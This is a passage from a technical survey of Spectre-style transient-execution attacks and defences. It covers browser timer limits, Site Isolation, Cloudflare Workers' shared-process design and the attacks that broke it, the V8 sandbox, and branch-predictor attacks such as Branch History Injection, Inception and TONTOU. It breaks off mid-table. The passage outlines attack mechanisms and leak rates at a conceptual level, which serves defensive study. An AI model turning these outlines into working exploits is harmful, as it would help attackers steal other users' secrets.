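While compiler engineers worked on these defences, browser makers tried to stop attackers from measuring time precisely. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how most major browsers reduced the precision of JavaScript's timer to 20 microseconds or even 1 millisecond and added random variation. These browsers also disabled SharedArrayBuffer, memory that two threads can use at once, because a script could keep a running count there in one thread and read it from another as a clock.

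This seems as if it should work. On a fast processor, a read from the first-level cache takes about 3 cycles and one from the second level about 12, a difference of 3 nanoseconds. A clock that advances once every microsecond is far too coarse to show it in a single measurement. Averaging many measurements helps only slowly. Let *d* be the difference between the two cases and *s* the random error (standard deviation) of one measurement. After *n* measurements of each case, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). To make *d* three times as large as this error, the attacker needs

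*n* = 2(3*s*/*d*)²

measurements of each case. If *d* is 100 nanoseconds and *s* is 1 millisecond, *n* is 1.8 billion. At one microsecond per measurement, each case would take half an hour.

The square in the formula also helps the attacker, because making *d* 10,000 times larger makes *n* 100 million times smaller. The attacker can enlarge *d* by repeating the operation 10,000 times between two clock readings. The small differences add up to 1 millisecond while the error in reading the clock stays the same, so 18 measurements of each case are enough, which takes 180,000 operations per case instead of 1.8 billion.

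Enlarging a timing difference before measuring it is called *amplification*. Mcilroy and colleagues proved in their model that it defeats any clock with a steady average rate and a bounded error. They also argued that it works for almost every optimisation. An optimisation that makes programs a certain percentage faster must keep saving time however long a program runs, so an attacker can trigger it as often as necessary. A processor could try to hide the savings by making the program wait, but that would cancel them. A coarser clock therefore lowers the leak rate without closing the channel.

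Simple repetition is slow because the attacker has to repeat the transient read each time. Later methods need only one transient read. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several that exploit how a cache chooses which line to evict. The attacker arranges a sequence of reads so that the presence of a single line causes many later reads to miss the cache. Interrupts from the operating system disturb this arrangement and kept the resulting delay below half a millisecond in early versions. Purnal and colleagues later reached a delay of 5 milliseconds, and up to 350 milliseconds with instructions that load data into the cache in advance.

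Coarse clocks also harmed legitimate websites. AutoCAD's web version, for example, needed SharedArrayBuffer. Reis and colleagues did not think the loss was worthwhile, because scripts could find other sources of time and transient instructions can leak data through channels other than the cache.

### Site Isolation

Chrome's developers had already spent several years building another defence, *Site Isolation*, which gives each website its own process. They were building it to limit the damage from ordinary bugs in the code that displays pages. The project took five years in all and changed or added about 450,000 lines of code. Spectre made it urgent, and Google turned it on for desktop users in mid-2018. Site Isolation assumes that a script can read everything in its own process, so it keeps other sites' data out of that process.

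The hardest part was handling *iframes*, which are pages embedded inside other pages. Previously, an attacker could embed a victim's site in a page to bring the victim's data into the attacker's process. Chrome now loads an embedded page from another site in a separate process and combines the images of the two on the screen. A page that embeds pages from four other sites now needs five processes instead of one. Even searching for a word on a page had to change, because no single process contains the whole page any more.

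A page can also request another site's files, for example by asking for a bank statement as if it were an image. The browser could not display it, but the contents would already be in the attacker's process. Chrome therefore withholds HTML, JSON and XML files (the formats that usually carry private data) from other sites' processes unless the server permits sharing. Many servers label their files wrongly, so Chrome also inspects the beginning of a file before blocking it. Chrome would have blocked 20 percent of responses and broken many pages if it had trusted the labels alone, but with the inspection it blocks less than 1 percent.

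Over two weeks in October 2018, Reis and colleagues compared Windows users with and without Site Isolation to measure its overhead. At the busiest end of the range, the number of page processes rose by roughly half, from 35 to 53. But each process did less work, and total memory use rose by only 9 to 13 percent, or from 610 to 685 megabytes for the median user. The time until a page first showed its content increased by at most 2.25 percent, although going back to a recent page slowed down more. These modest increases depend on typical browsing habits. When the researchers opened a single page that needed ten processes, with no other tabs to share them, memory use rose by 89 percent. Cloudflare instead kept thousands of customers' scripts in one process to avoid such overheads, according to Schwarzl and colleagues.

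Site Isolation leaves some things together:

- *Pages under one registered domain.* Chrome treats `alice.example.com` and `bob.example.com` as the same site, because some pages change their declared origin within a domain while they run. Up to 13.4 percent of page loads did so.
- *Images, video, scripts and style sheets from other sites.* Web pages have always been allowed to include these, so Chrome still delivers them to the page's process.
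- *Browser extensions.* At first, Chrome let several extensions share a process to save memory.

Site Isolation also relies on the operating system and the processor to separate processes, so it does not stop attacks such as RIDL that read data across that boundary. After turning on Site Isolation, Google weakened Chrome's defences within each process to recover the lost speed. It restored SharedArrayBuffer and more precise clocks and removed V8's compiler defences, so a page that still shared a process with an attacker had little protection against Spectre.

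### Attacks on browsers from 2021 to 2025

In March 2021 Stephen Röttger and Artur Janc of Google published a web page that demonstrated this. Their script used variant 1 to read memory from its own process in Chrome 88, at about 1 kilobyte per second on an Intel Skylake chip. Another version worked with a clock no more precise than 1 millisecond and read 60 bytes per second, six times the rate the V8 team had given for JavaScript with a coarse clock. Google did not change V8 in response. It urged website developers to stop browsers from loading their files into other sites' processes, by sending instructions with those files.

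The Google script could reach only memory within a limited distance of one of its own arrays. *Spook.js*, published later in 2021 by Ayush Agarwal and colleagues, used type confusion to reach any address in the process, at around 500 bytes per second on Intel chips and Apple's M1. The attack worked between pages or extensions that Site Isolation left in the same process. A blog on Tumblr, where users' pages had addresses under `tumblr.com`, could read data from other Tumblr pages in its process. A malicious extension could read passwords from LastPass, a password manager that also runs as an extension. Google responded to the extension attack by separating extensions from each other in Chrome 92. To prevent attacks between users' pages and its own login pages, a company that hosts users' pages can move them to a different domain from the login pages, or register its domain on a public list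 that makes browsers treat each subdomain as a separate site.

Firefox was vulnerable to similar attacks. Schwarzl and colleagues mention one that could read arbitrary memory by exploiting how Firefox stores floating-point numbers and pointers in the same format, and another that used wrongly predicted returns in WebAssembly to steal login tokens.

Safari had no equivalent of Site Isolation. In *iLeakage* (2023), Jason Kim and colleagues found that when a script opened another website in a new window, Safari put both pages in the same process. This let them read subject lines from a Gmail inbox, or a password that a password manager had filled in. The attack got past two of Safari's defences, a coarse clock and changes to how it stores pointers. After about five minutes of preparation, it read 64 characters in around 30 seconds, or about two bytes per second, which is slow compared with Spook.js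 but fast enough to steal a password. Every browser on the iPhone was also exposed, because Apple required them all to use Safari's engine. At the time of publication, Apple had a setting that put such windows in separate processes, but it was only available on Macs, off by default and marked as unstable.

In January 2025, Kim and colleagues published two more attacks, which exploited new kinds of guesses in Apple's processors. *SLAP* affects the M2 and later chips, which use the pattern of a program's earlier reads to predict the address it will read next. The attacker trains the processor with a regular pattern so that it reads past the end of an array. *FLOP* affects the M3 and later chips, which predict the value a read will return if the same instruction has repeatedly returned that value before. A wrong value can lead the processor to skip a safety check or use data of the wrong type.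 The researchers used SLAP to recover email text and browsing activity from Safari, and FLOP to recover location history, calendar entries and credit card details from Safari and Chrome. Apple said it saw no immediate risk to users and planned to address the problems in a later update.

V8's engineers could not have defended against SLAP and FLOP in 2018, because these chips did not yet have the predictors those attacks exploit. Separate processes limit such attacks. Every browser attack described here read secrets only from the process that was running the attacker's code.

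### Chrome, Firefox and Safari in 2026

Desktop Chrome has isolated all sites since 2018. On Android, where memory is scarcer, the Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) announced isolation only for sites where users enter passwords. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation* page, Chrome on Android isolates only some sites. A site that isn't isolated may share a process with an attacker's page.

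Mozilla began a similar redesign of Firefox under the name Project Fission. In 2019, gHacks' *Firefox's Project Fission* called it a mammoth task that would involve nearly every Firefox engineering team. Mozilla turned on site isolation for all desktop users with Firefox 95 in December 2021. Browsers' JIT compilers are still a target, though. Kovacs (2026) reports an attack on them, called Branch Target Reuse, in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*.

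Safari is years behind on site isolation. In 2023 a developer of WebKit, Safari's engine, wrote on the webkit-dev mailing list that the work was in its "early stages" and had "a long way to go". By June 2026 it was much further along. Liu (2026) added a setting to WebKit's test software that simulates a browser with site isolation on by default, and Jenner (2026) proposed using it on all of WebKit's test machines. The need to simulate that default suggests that Safari had not yet adopted it. The contents list in WebKit's (2026) September announcement of Safari 27.0 does not mention site isolation either, though a list of headline features could omit such a change.

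## 2020 to 2026: many customers' code in one process at Cloudflare Workers

While browser makers were moving websites into separate processes, Cloudflare ran many customers' code in one. The company uses data centres around the world to deliver and protect websites. Its Workers service runs short programs that customers write in JavaScript or WebAssembly, for example to change a web page on its way to a visitor. Each program, or *worker*, has its own V8 isolate, and a single process holds the isolates of thousands of customers.

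A worker that could read all of its process's memory could steal other customers' passwords and keys. *LeakLess* (Rostamipoor, Ghavamnia and Polychronakis, 2025) cites a Cloudflare figure that about three million workers refer to secrets the company stores for them.

### Cloudflare's case for sharing a process

Cloudflare's *Mitigating Spectre and Other Security Threats* (2020) explains that every customer's code runs in all of Cloudflare's locations, which then numbered 200. An ordinary cloud company can send all requests for a rarely used program to one machine in a large data centre, but Cloudflare has to keep the program available everywhere, including in places with room for only a few machines. Each machine therefore hosts thousands of active customers, which leaves a couple of megabytes of memory for each, less than a process needs.

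Separate processes would also take more processor time. Many workers need less than a millisecond per request, so one core may switch between thousands of customers every second. Switching between processes takes longer than switching between isolates, and each worker would have to communicate with the rest of the system across a process boundary. Cloudflare estimated that giving each customer a process could easily multiply the processor time by ten, and argued that only large companies could then afford the service.

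Cloudflare also argued that separate processes would not solve the problem. Researchers kept finding new variants of Spectre, and each patch blocked only the variants already known, even between virtual machines. Attacks such as Foreshadow and RIDL support this argument. Cloudflare wanted a defence against the whole class of attacks, so it chose to stop attackers from measuring time.

Cloudflare had more freedom to withhold precise clocks from customers' code than browser makers or companies that rent out virtual machines. Its customers cannot upload machine code, so they cannot use the processor's cycle counter or its cache-flush instruction. Workers was also a new service, with no existing programs that needed a precise clock. In mid-2017, before Spectre became public, Cloudflare stopped the clock while a worker computes, so readings before and after a calculation are identical. Workers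 also have no threads or shared memory from which an attacker could build a clock.

A worker can still ask another computer for the time. Cloudflare expected network delays to make an attack timed this way very slow, and argued that this would give the operator more ways to interfere. If an attack takes hours, the operator can notice it and move the worker. If it takes days, the operator can restart the whole system first, which changes where everything is in memory and forces the attacker to search for the secret again. Daily restarts were still a proposal in 2020, but Cloudflare later adopted them.

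Cloudflare compared slowing Spectre attacks down to encryption, which anyone with enough time could break by trying every key. But cryptographers can calculate how long that would take, while Cloudflare was relying on the speed of known attacks and its impression that new ones tended to be slower.

The service had other layers of protection, mainly against ordinary bugs. The process cannot open files or connect to the network directly, and Cloudflare installed V8 security patches within 24 hours. Cloudflare also ran several of these processes on each machine, so that customers on the free plan did not share one with large companies. Its developer documentation still describes this arrangement, but Schwarzl and colleagues reported in 2026 that each machine ran only one process.

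### The first test and Dynamic Process Isolation

Cloudflare asked researchers at Graz University of Technology, some of whom had helped to discover Spectre, to test these defences. In *Dynamic Process Isolation*, Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues (2021) attacked a local copy of the system. Their worker used variant 1 to read another worker's data one bit at a time. It repeated each read many times to enlarge the timing difference and used a time server to measure how long the repetitions took. Each bit took about 30 seconds, a rate of about 120 bits per hour.

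This was an estimate of the best an attacker could achieve with the method. The time server ran on the same machine, which was otherwise idle, and the researchers knew where the secret was. They assumed every transient read would succeed, although only 54 percent did in their measurements. The attack also needed far more computing time than the 50 milliseconds Cloudflare then allowed by default. Cloudflare later raised the limit for paying customers to 30 seconds.

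Cloudflare judged in *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) that the attack would be "too slow to be interesting" under real conditions, because the contents of memory would probably change before the attacker found anything useful. But the company did not want to rely on this argument alone. The Graz researchers warned that slow demonstrations of such attacks often need only more engineering to become practical.

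Together they developed *Dynamic Process Isolation*, which gives a worker its own process only if the worker behaves suspiciously. Its detector uses the processor's counters for events such as branches and cache misses. A Spectre attack repeats a small piece of code, so it runs many branches but uses few pages of code. The detector therefore divides the number of branches by the number of times the processor looks up the address of a code page. In the test attack, this ratio was 34 standard deviations above that of the average worker.

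A worker in its own process still works normally, so some false alarms are acceptable. On Cloudflare's machines, the detector flagged 0.61 percent of harmless workers and added 2 percent to the running time. A much stricter threshold would have flagged 21 percent of them. The researchers first tried recording every mispredicted branch, but this added 50 percent to the running time on the live system.

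They also measured the overhead of separate processes. Typical small workers used eight times as much processor time and two to five times as much memory, so Cloudflare's estimate of a tenfold increase was roughly right for them. One unusually demanding worker used only about 60 percent more processor time. If all workers did the same amount of work and each isolated worker used eight times the processor time, isolating 0.61 percent of them would add about 4 percent to the total, while isolating all of them would add 700 percent.

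An attacker could avoid detection by repeating each read fewer times, but this weakened the signal so much that the leak rate fell to about one bit per hour. Schwarzl and colleagues concluded that their method gave statistically the same protection as giving every customer a separate process. To reach this conclusion, they assumed that an attack was too slow to obtain anything valuable in one execution, so the detector would have time to act before the next.

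### The 2026 attack on the live service

Martin Schwarzl later joined Cloudflare and tested this assumption with a colleague there and three researchers from the University of Edinburgh. They did the work in 2024 and early 2025 and published it in August 2026. They attacked the live service with all its defences switched on, but read data only from workers they had set up themselves. They read up to 12 bits per second, with 99.16 percent of the bits correct. They also stole a login token, which a program uses to prove that a user has signed in, from another worker in the same process.

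| | Test published in 2021 | Test published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Local copy with no other load | Live service, at night |
| Leak rate | 120 bits per hour, estimated | Up to 12 bits per second, measured |
| Time to read 256 bits | 2 hours 8 minutes | 21 seconds |

At this accuracy, about two bits of a 256-bit key would be wrong, so an attacker would have to read the key more than once. Reading it repeatedly would still take only a minute or two.

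Cached and uncached reads differ by nanoseconds, but timings taken over a network can be off by several milliseconds. The 2021 attack overcame this error by repetition alone, while the new attack also used a cache-based amplification method from earlier browser attacks. Over 28 hours on the live service, the median difference between the cached and uncached cases was 1.17 milliseconds, and the difference appeared in all 253 measurement sessions.

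The researchers chose favourable conditions to measure the leak rate, using a particular machine at night, when its processors were 10 to 25 percent busy. Under heavier load the attack was slower and failed more often. But real attackers can also choose a quiet time, or a data centre where it is night.

The design of Workers made it easy for an attacker to run code alongside a victim's. On Amazon's EC2 in 2009, Ristenpart and colleagues had to search for a server they could share with their target. Any Cloudflare server can run any customer's worker, and the 2026 team could usually get a chosen worker to start in the same process as their own. Cloudflare's servers also use similar AMD processors, so an attack developed on one is likely to work on others.

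The frozen clock failed because it restricts only what a worker can read, and other computers can still measure how long the worker takes. Workers have to communicate with the outside world to be useful, and Schwarzl and colleagues see no way to prevent remote timing as long as a worker can contact a server the attacker controls. Even a time server 1,200 kilometres away was precise enough to distinguish the enlarged signals.

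The detector failed for two reasons. First, it moved a suspicious worker only after the current execution had finished, and a feature meant for long-running programs let the researchers keep one execution going for more than 20 hours. At the full rate, an attacker could read about 108 kilobytes in 20 hours. Second, communicating with the time server required a lot of other code to run, which increased the number of code-page lookups and brought the suspicious ratio back into the normal range.

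Cloudflare's account of the research, *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* by Schwarzl and Pedersen, attributes the failure to a limitation in how the company had implemented the detector. The research paper calls both weaknesses fundamental to this kind of detection, a difference The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) also points out. The delay looks like an implementation fault, since a detector can act while a program is still running. Cloudflare says it has improved the handling of long executions and heavy network traffic. But attackers write their own workers and can add harmless activity to disguise the harmful part, so any detector based on a program's behaviour remains open to evasion.

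Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used such an attack in the previous three years. This is limited reassurance, because its detector did not recognise the researchers' attack. Shortly before publication, Cloudflare's documentation still said the company had not managed to develop a remote timing attack that worked on the live service.

### The V8 sandbox and memory protection keys

By then, Cloudflare had added two stronger defences, which Corry and Gupta described in *Safe in the sandbox* in September 2025. The first, the *V8 sandbox*, changes how V8 stores *pointers*, the memory addresses through which one piece of data refers to another. To save memory, V8 already stored most pointers as 32-bit offsets from a fixed base address. These offsets can reach only the 4 gigabytes that follow the base. A few kinds of object, including arrays of raw numbers, still contained full 64-bit pointers.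 The 2026 attack used speculative type confusion to make the processor treat a number chosen by the attacker as one of these pointers, so the attack could read any address in the process.

The V8 sandbox replaces these remaining pointers with offsets. Offsets to arrays of raw data have 33 bits and can reach 8 gigabytes, the size of the whole sandbox. If an attacker changes an offset, the resulting address is still inside the attacker's own sandbox.

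Google developed the V8 sandbox to limit the damage from ordinary memory bugs. Originally, all isolates in a process had to share one sandbox, which limited their JavaScript objects to 4 gigabytes in total. This was far too little for Cloudflare, so it commissioned the software company Igalia to add support for several sandboxes per process. Each isolate now has its own. On most of Cloudflare's machines, a process has 128 terabytes of address space, enough for about 16,000 sandboxes.

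The second defence uses *memory protection keys*, a feature of recent processors that restricts access within a process. Each page of memory has a key number, and each thread has a list of the keys it may use. The system can change this list quickly when it switches between workers. Only 15 keys are usable, and V8 needs some for its compilers, which leaves about 12 to protect thousands of isolates.

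If Cloudflare assigns the 12 keys at random, an attacker and a victim have different keys in 11 cases out of 12, or 92 percent, and the processor then blocks the attacker's read. In a process with 2,000 customers, an attacker would still share a key with about 167 others.

To protect neighbours completely, Cloudflare assigns the keys in a fixed rotation. An attacker who has corrupted an array inside a sandbox may be able to read past the sandbox's end. The furthest such a read can reach is the largest 32-bit index times the size of an 8-byte number:

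2³² × 8 bytes = 32 gigabytes.

No two sandboxes within this distance have the same key, so the processor blocks every such read of another customer's sandbox. The V8 sandbox limits how far a read can reach, and the keys protect the other sandboxes within that range. If an attacker found another gadget that could read any address, about one sandbox in 12 would again be exposed.

The keys are less effective against Spectre than against ordinary bugs because a transient read with the wrong key does not raise an exception. In normal execution, such a read does raise one, and Cloudflare stops the worker and investigates. Schwarzl and colleagues made the same point in 2021 about transient reads of invalid addresses. An attacker can therefore keep trying without triggering an investigation this way. The keys also protect against Spectre only if the processor checks them before it passes data to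 transient instructions. Older Intel chips passed on data from kernel pages before enforcing the permission bit, which made Meltdown possible.

### What remains open

The 2026 team confirmed on a local copy that the V8 sandbox stops their attack. They calculated the share of reads that would fail with the keys in place, but did not report a new attack on the repaired service. They note that many kinds of V8 object do not yet use the sandbox's offsets, and that attackers might find other gadgets. Schwarzl and Pedersen say that neither defence fully protects against Spectre.

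Schwarzl and colleagues conclude that a service like Workers needs isolation enforced by hardware, because restricted clocks and detection were not enough. Their evidence is strong. Better engineering of the attack increased the estimated leak rate 360-fold, which undermines Cloudflare's original argument that it could keep attacks too slow to matter. The V8 team had likewise concluded in 2019 that a language alone could not protect secrets.

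Running many customers' code in one process can still be reasonable, because protection keys, a hardware defence, work inside a process and separate processes have a measured overhead. Cloudflare continues to keep its customers together. But 12 keys are too few for thousands of customers, so their security still depends partly on the V8 sandbox. A customer whose secrets are worth a determined attack is better protected in a separate process, although attacks on the processor can cross that boundary too.

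Hardware that could distinguish more customers would help. Schwarzl and colleagues mention a research design that uses Intel's memory encryption to separate up to 32,000 customers in one process, but they do not know how much it would slow down a service like Workers. Rostamipoor and colleagues add that this design does not address transient execution.

### Swivel: a compiler defence for WebAssembly

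For WebAssembly, researchers have tried to make the compiler's output safe even when the processor mispredicts a jump. *Swivel* (Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues, 2021) divides a program into short blocks of instructions. Jumps may lead only to the start of a block, and each block forces every memory address into the program's sandbox before using it. If the processor jumps to the wrong block, it still runs the instructions that restrict the address.

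This prevents a malicious program from reading outside its sandbox. An attacker may also train the branch predictor so that another customer's program, or the system that runs them all, leaks its own data. Separate processes do not reliably prevent this either. Swivel offers two levels of protection against it:

- The *randomised* version puts each sandbox at an unpredictable address and clears the stored jump targets when the processor switches between programs. In standard benchmarks it made programs at most 10.3 percent slower. It makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.
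- The *deterministic* version is meant to eliminate them. Software cannot directly clear the direction predictor, so on existing chips the compiler replaces conditional branches with indirect jumps, whose predictor it can clear. Programs became 3.3 to 86.1 percent slower. A variant that uses newer Intel security features slowed them by 8.0 to 240.2 percent.

Speculation barriers would have made the same programs 1.8 to 7.3 times slower. Swivel also uses protection keys, but only to separate the host system from the sandboxes, because there are too few keys to separate thousands of customers. Swivel does not protect JavaScript, and it does not cover Meltdown-type attacks, which Disselkoen and colleagues considered already fixed in recent processors.

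### LeakLess: keeping secrets out of the process

LeakLess assumes that an attacker can read the shared process's memory. A developer marks a secret in the program, such as the password it uses to contact a payment service. LeakLess encrypts the secret before the program starts, and the program handles only the encrypted version. When the program sends a request to the payment service, the request passes through a separate process that holds the encryption keys and runs no customers' code. This process decrypts the password and forwards the request.

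Attackers who read the shared process's memory obtain only the encrypted password. They could put it into a request from their own program to get the separate process to decrypt it. LeakLess prevents this by using a different encryption key for each customer's application, so the decryption produces meaningless data.

Rostamipoor and colleagues built LeakLess for Spin, a WebAssembly platform. In stress tests, it reduced the number of requests the system could handle by up to 8.5 percent when both processes ran on one machine, and by up to 2.8 percent when the separate process ran on another. Using two machines also protects the keys from attacks that cross process or virtual machine boundaries.

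The researchers collected 1,074 public applications of this kind and found sensitive data in 449 of them. LeakLess could fully protect 407 of these and partly protect another 33. It works best for secrets that a program merely passes on. If a program has to calculate with a secret, the separate process must do the calculation, and LeakLess supports this only for a few common operations, such as signing login tokens. Schwarzl and colleagues doubt that the approach would scale to Workers, where an entire request may be sensitive and the worker may need to process its contents. Developers also have to mark every secret themselves, and LeakLess does not protect any they miss.

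## 2022 to 2026: branch predictor defences and the attacks that got past them

Swivel clears stored jump targets between programs because one program can train the branch predictor to misdirect another. Chip makers had meanwhile tried to solve this problem, Spectre variant 2, in hardware. Newer chips avoid the slowdown of retpolines by keeping the predictions but separating them by privilege level, so that an ordinary program's training does not affect the kernel. By 2022 the major operating systems relied on this separation, and engineers generally assumed it was enough to prevent practical attacks. Researchers have since bypassed it and most of the repairs that followed.

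### What the chips keep apart

Intel's version is *Enhanced Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation* (eIBRS). The operating system turns it on once, when the machine starts. The original IBRS was much slower because the system had to reactivate it at every entry to the kernel. With eIBRS, the processor distinguishes four modes: the host's kernel, the host's ordinary programs, a guest's kernel and a guest's ordinary programs. *Branch History Injection* (Barberis, Frigo and colleagues, 2022) models eIBRS as a label on each entry in the branch target buffer. While the kernel runs, the processor ignores entries with an ordinary program's label. Arm's equivalent, CSV2, works in much the same way. Linux replaced retpolines with eIBRS on Intel chips from Cascade Lake onward, as did Windows and the Xen and KVM hypervisors.

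The label covers only the stored destinations, so the branch history, the record of recently taken branches, still carries over when a program enters the kernel. Two programs in the same mode can still use each other's entries unless the operating system issues an IBPB between them, and the kernel still uses predictions from its own earlier branches. The separation between modes has also had gaps. According to Semiconductor Engineering (2025), the VMScape attack let a guest steer predictions in the host's ordinary programs on AMD chips.

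AMD's *Automatic IBRS* (AutoIBRS) works differently from Intel's eIBRS, despite the similar name. In *Training Solo*, Wiebing and Giuffrida (2025) trained the processor to predict one destination for an indirect branch in the kernel, then changed the branch's destination. Intel chips with eIBRS still speculatively ran the code at the old destination, while AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips fetched that code but never ran it. Besides separating the kernel's predictions from those of other programs, AutoIBRS therefore stops the processor from speculatively running code at the predicted destinations of the kernel's indirect jumps and calls, though not of its returns.

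### Shared history and self-training

The processor finds an entry in the branch target buffer by combining the address of the current branch with the branch history. Barberis and colleagues exploited this in *Branch History Injection* (BHI). Suppose the kernel contains two indirect branches, A and B, and B regularly jumps to code that would leak a secret if it ran with the values in use at A. The attacker's program takes a chosen series of jumps and then makes a system call that leads to A. If the series is right, A's address and the attacker's history select the entry for B, and the processor speculatively continues at B's destination. The kernel created that entry, so its label is correct and eIBRS allows the processor to use it.

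The attacker can choose only among destinations that the kernel's own branches have used, which makes suitable gadgets scarce. Barberis and colleagues got around this by using their own eBPF program, and read kernel memory at 160 bytes per second on Intel chips with eIBRS. Arm's design had the same flaw. The researchers recommended going back to retpolines and closing eBPF to ordinary users. Linux made the eBPF restriction the default.

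In 2024 the InSpectre Gadget project showed that BHI also works with code already in the kernel (Trujillo and Yan, *TONTOU*, 2026). Intel then recommended that the kernel run a loop of harmless branches to overwrite the branch history whenever a program enters the kernel. Newer chips have a setting called BHI_DIS_S that separates the history in hardware, and the newest have this protection built in, under the name BHI_NO.

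Wiebing and Giuffrida found that BHI_NO and BHI_DIS_S behave differently, although Intel says BHI_NO means that BHI_DIS_S is always on. With BHI_DIS_S, the chips they tested ignored branch history entirely while the kernel ran. A Lunar Lake core with BHI_NO used the history again once the kernel had executed 129 branches, apparently because the attacker's jumps had dropped out of it by then.

All these repairs work only if the attacker has to bring a branch destination or history across the boundary. Wiebing and Giuffrida asked what an attacker could do if the separation were perfect. They found three ways to attack Intel chips through *self-training*, in which the attacker gets the kernel to mistrain the predictor on the kernel's own branches.

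The first uses the filters that Linux lets any program install, for example to restrict its own system calls. Programmers write these filters in classic BPF, which is simpler than eBPF and still open to ordinary users. Each condition in a filter becomes a branch in the kernel, so an attacker can write a filter that builds up the branch history the attack needs after the kernel has cleared the old one. The attack read kernel memory at 1.7 kilobytes per second on Lunar Lake, then Intel's latest generation.

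In the second, the attacker forces the predictor to ignore history and rely on addresses alone. Two kernel branches whose addresses match in certain bits then share a predictor entry. Such pairs are rare. Wiebing and Giuffrida counted 898 potentially exploitable gadgets but did not build an attack from them.

The third surprised even the researchers. A *direct* branch has its destination written into the instruction, so it should not affect predictions for indirect branches. On Intel's 10th and 11th generation chips, however, the processor sometimes used the destination of a direct branch to predict an indirect one elsewhere. Intel calls this flaw *Indirect Target Selection*. It leaked kernel memory at 17 kilobytes per second. IBPB did not erase these predictions, which reopened attacks between programs and between virtual machines. On some chips eIBRS also failed between guest and host,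 and the researchers read a hypervisor's memory at 8.5 kilobytes per second.

Intel could correct this last flaw with microcode and operating system changes. The first two methods are harder to prevent because they work even when the separation functions as intended. Intel recommended clearing the branch history again after each filter runs, and added an instruction called the *Indirect Branch History Fence*, which stops later predictions from using earlier history.

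Two processor optimisations, which Zhu and Biondi (2025) examined in *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks*, can also make the branch history wrong. Arm's Cortex-A72 leaves branches that always go the same way out of the history because they help little with prediction, but an attacker can evict the stored status that marks a branch as one of these. Processors may also record a predicted branch before they know whether the prediction was right. Using eBPF, Zhu and Biondi leaked kernel memory at 24,628 bits, or about 3 kilobytes, per second. On Linux with default settings, an attacker would first need permission to load eBPF programs.

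### Predictions from unexpected places

*Retbleed* (2022) undermined that year's advice to return to retpolines. Retpolines rely on the processor predicting returns only from the return stack, and the paper showed that this does not always happen on older Intel chips and on AMD chips, where Linux still used retpolines. On the Intel chips, a long chain of returns can empty the return stack, and the processor then uses predictions that an attacker can train. On the AMD chips, a return can take its prediction from an entry that the attacker has placed in the branch target buffer.

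The repairs also differed. On Intel chips, Linux began to track call depth and refill the return stack before it ran out. On AMD chips, it adopted *jmp2ret*, which sends every kernel return through one shared return instruction, so the kernel has only one branch predictor entry to clean when a program enters the kernel.

*Inception* (2023) got past jmp2ret on AMD's Zen 1 and Zen 2 chips by corrupting the return stack instead, and the same technique corrupts part of it on Zen 3 and Zen 4. These chips use the branch target buffer before they decode the next instruction, so they can predict a branch where the program has none. The processor usually detects the mistake too soon for an attacker to read arbitrary memory. But if the false entry is for a function call, the processor immediately puts a return address on the return stack and leaves it there after detecting the mistake. A later, real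 return then speculatively jumps to the attacker's gadget, and this second misprediction lasts long enough to leak a secret.

AMD responded with *Safe RET*. Immediately before each return, the kernel makes a harmless call, which puts a safe address on top of the return stack. The processor then predicts the return using that address instead of one an attacker left there earlier.

### Erasure that is incomplete or too early

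IBPB is supposed to erase all stored targets when the processor switches between programs. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) found that IBPB left some return predictions in place on Intel's Golden Cove and Raptor Cove cores because of a microcode bug.

To show that this mattered, Wikner needed a Spectre attack by one real program on another, and as far as he knew nobody had built one. His victim was a helper program, present on most Linux machines, that asks for the administrator's password. Before asking, it reads the file of password hashes into memory. It then reuses that memory for the characters the user types, which overwrite only a few bytes of the hashes. Wikner trained a chain of returns in his own program so that the victim would speculatively read one byte of a hash and reveal it through the cache.

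The attack worked, though Wikner calls its speed "incredibly low" and gives no rate. Intel had fixed the IBPB command in microcode earlier that year, but Linux issues IBPB between ordinary programs only if one of them requests it, and Chrome was the only program Wikner found that did. The fix therefore did not protect the helper program.

A year later, Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025), in *Branch Privilege Injection*, exploited the short delay between a branch running and the predictor recording its outcome. If the program enters the kernel during that delay, an Intel chip may label the new prediction as the kernel's, although the program created it. eIBRS then protects the attacker's prediction as if it were the kernel's own. The same kind of race breaks the separation between guest and hypervisor, and it lets predictions survive an IBPB. The researchers read kernel memory on six generations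 of Intel processors, at 5.6 kilobytes per second on Raptor Cove.

AMD concluded in *Privilege Desynchronization* (2025) that its chips were not affected. Intel issued another microcode update. The researchers said, in a statement quoted in HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*, that the update stopped the techniques they had used to detect the flaw and slowed an Alder Lake chip by up to 2.7 percent. Intel said in *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) that the effect on standard benchmarks was within normal variation between runs, and that it knew of no real-world use of any transient execution attack.

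### TONTOU: interrupts between cleaning and use

Even complete and timely erasure helps only if nothing retrains the predictor between the erasure and the protected branch. Trujillo and Yan, of MIT, call attacks on this interval *TONTOU*, for "time of neutralization to time of use". When the kernel clears the history on entry, the interval lasts until the kernel reaches the vulnerable branch, which may take a long time. With Safe RET, the interval is only two instructions, or tens of nanoseconds according to Gordon's *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* (2026).

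The two researchers used timers to interrupt the processor during this interval. Any Linux program can set a timer to the nanosecond. When it expires, the processor pauses its current work, runs a piece of kernel code called an interrupt handler, and resumes where it stopped. The handler contains branches that change the predictor's state. Engineers had regarded interrupts as harmless because the handler is trusted code and the attacker does not control what it does.

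On Intel chips, the interrupt alone is enough. If the same interrupt arrives shortly before two different kernel branches, the handler leaves a similar history before both, and the processor may use the first branch's destination as its prediction for the second. On AMD chips, the handler's calls and returns mostly cancel out, so Trujillo and Yan combined the interrupt with Inception. They planted a false call that takes effect inside the handler, after Safe RET has cleaned the return stack. When the handler finishes, the processor uses the attacker's address as its prediction for the kernel's return.

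To exploit an interval of two instructions, the researchers used the core's other thread to push those instructions out of the cache, which made the processor wait for them. They tested four processors with code they had added to the kernel.

| Processor | Defence | Attempts that caused a misprediction |
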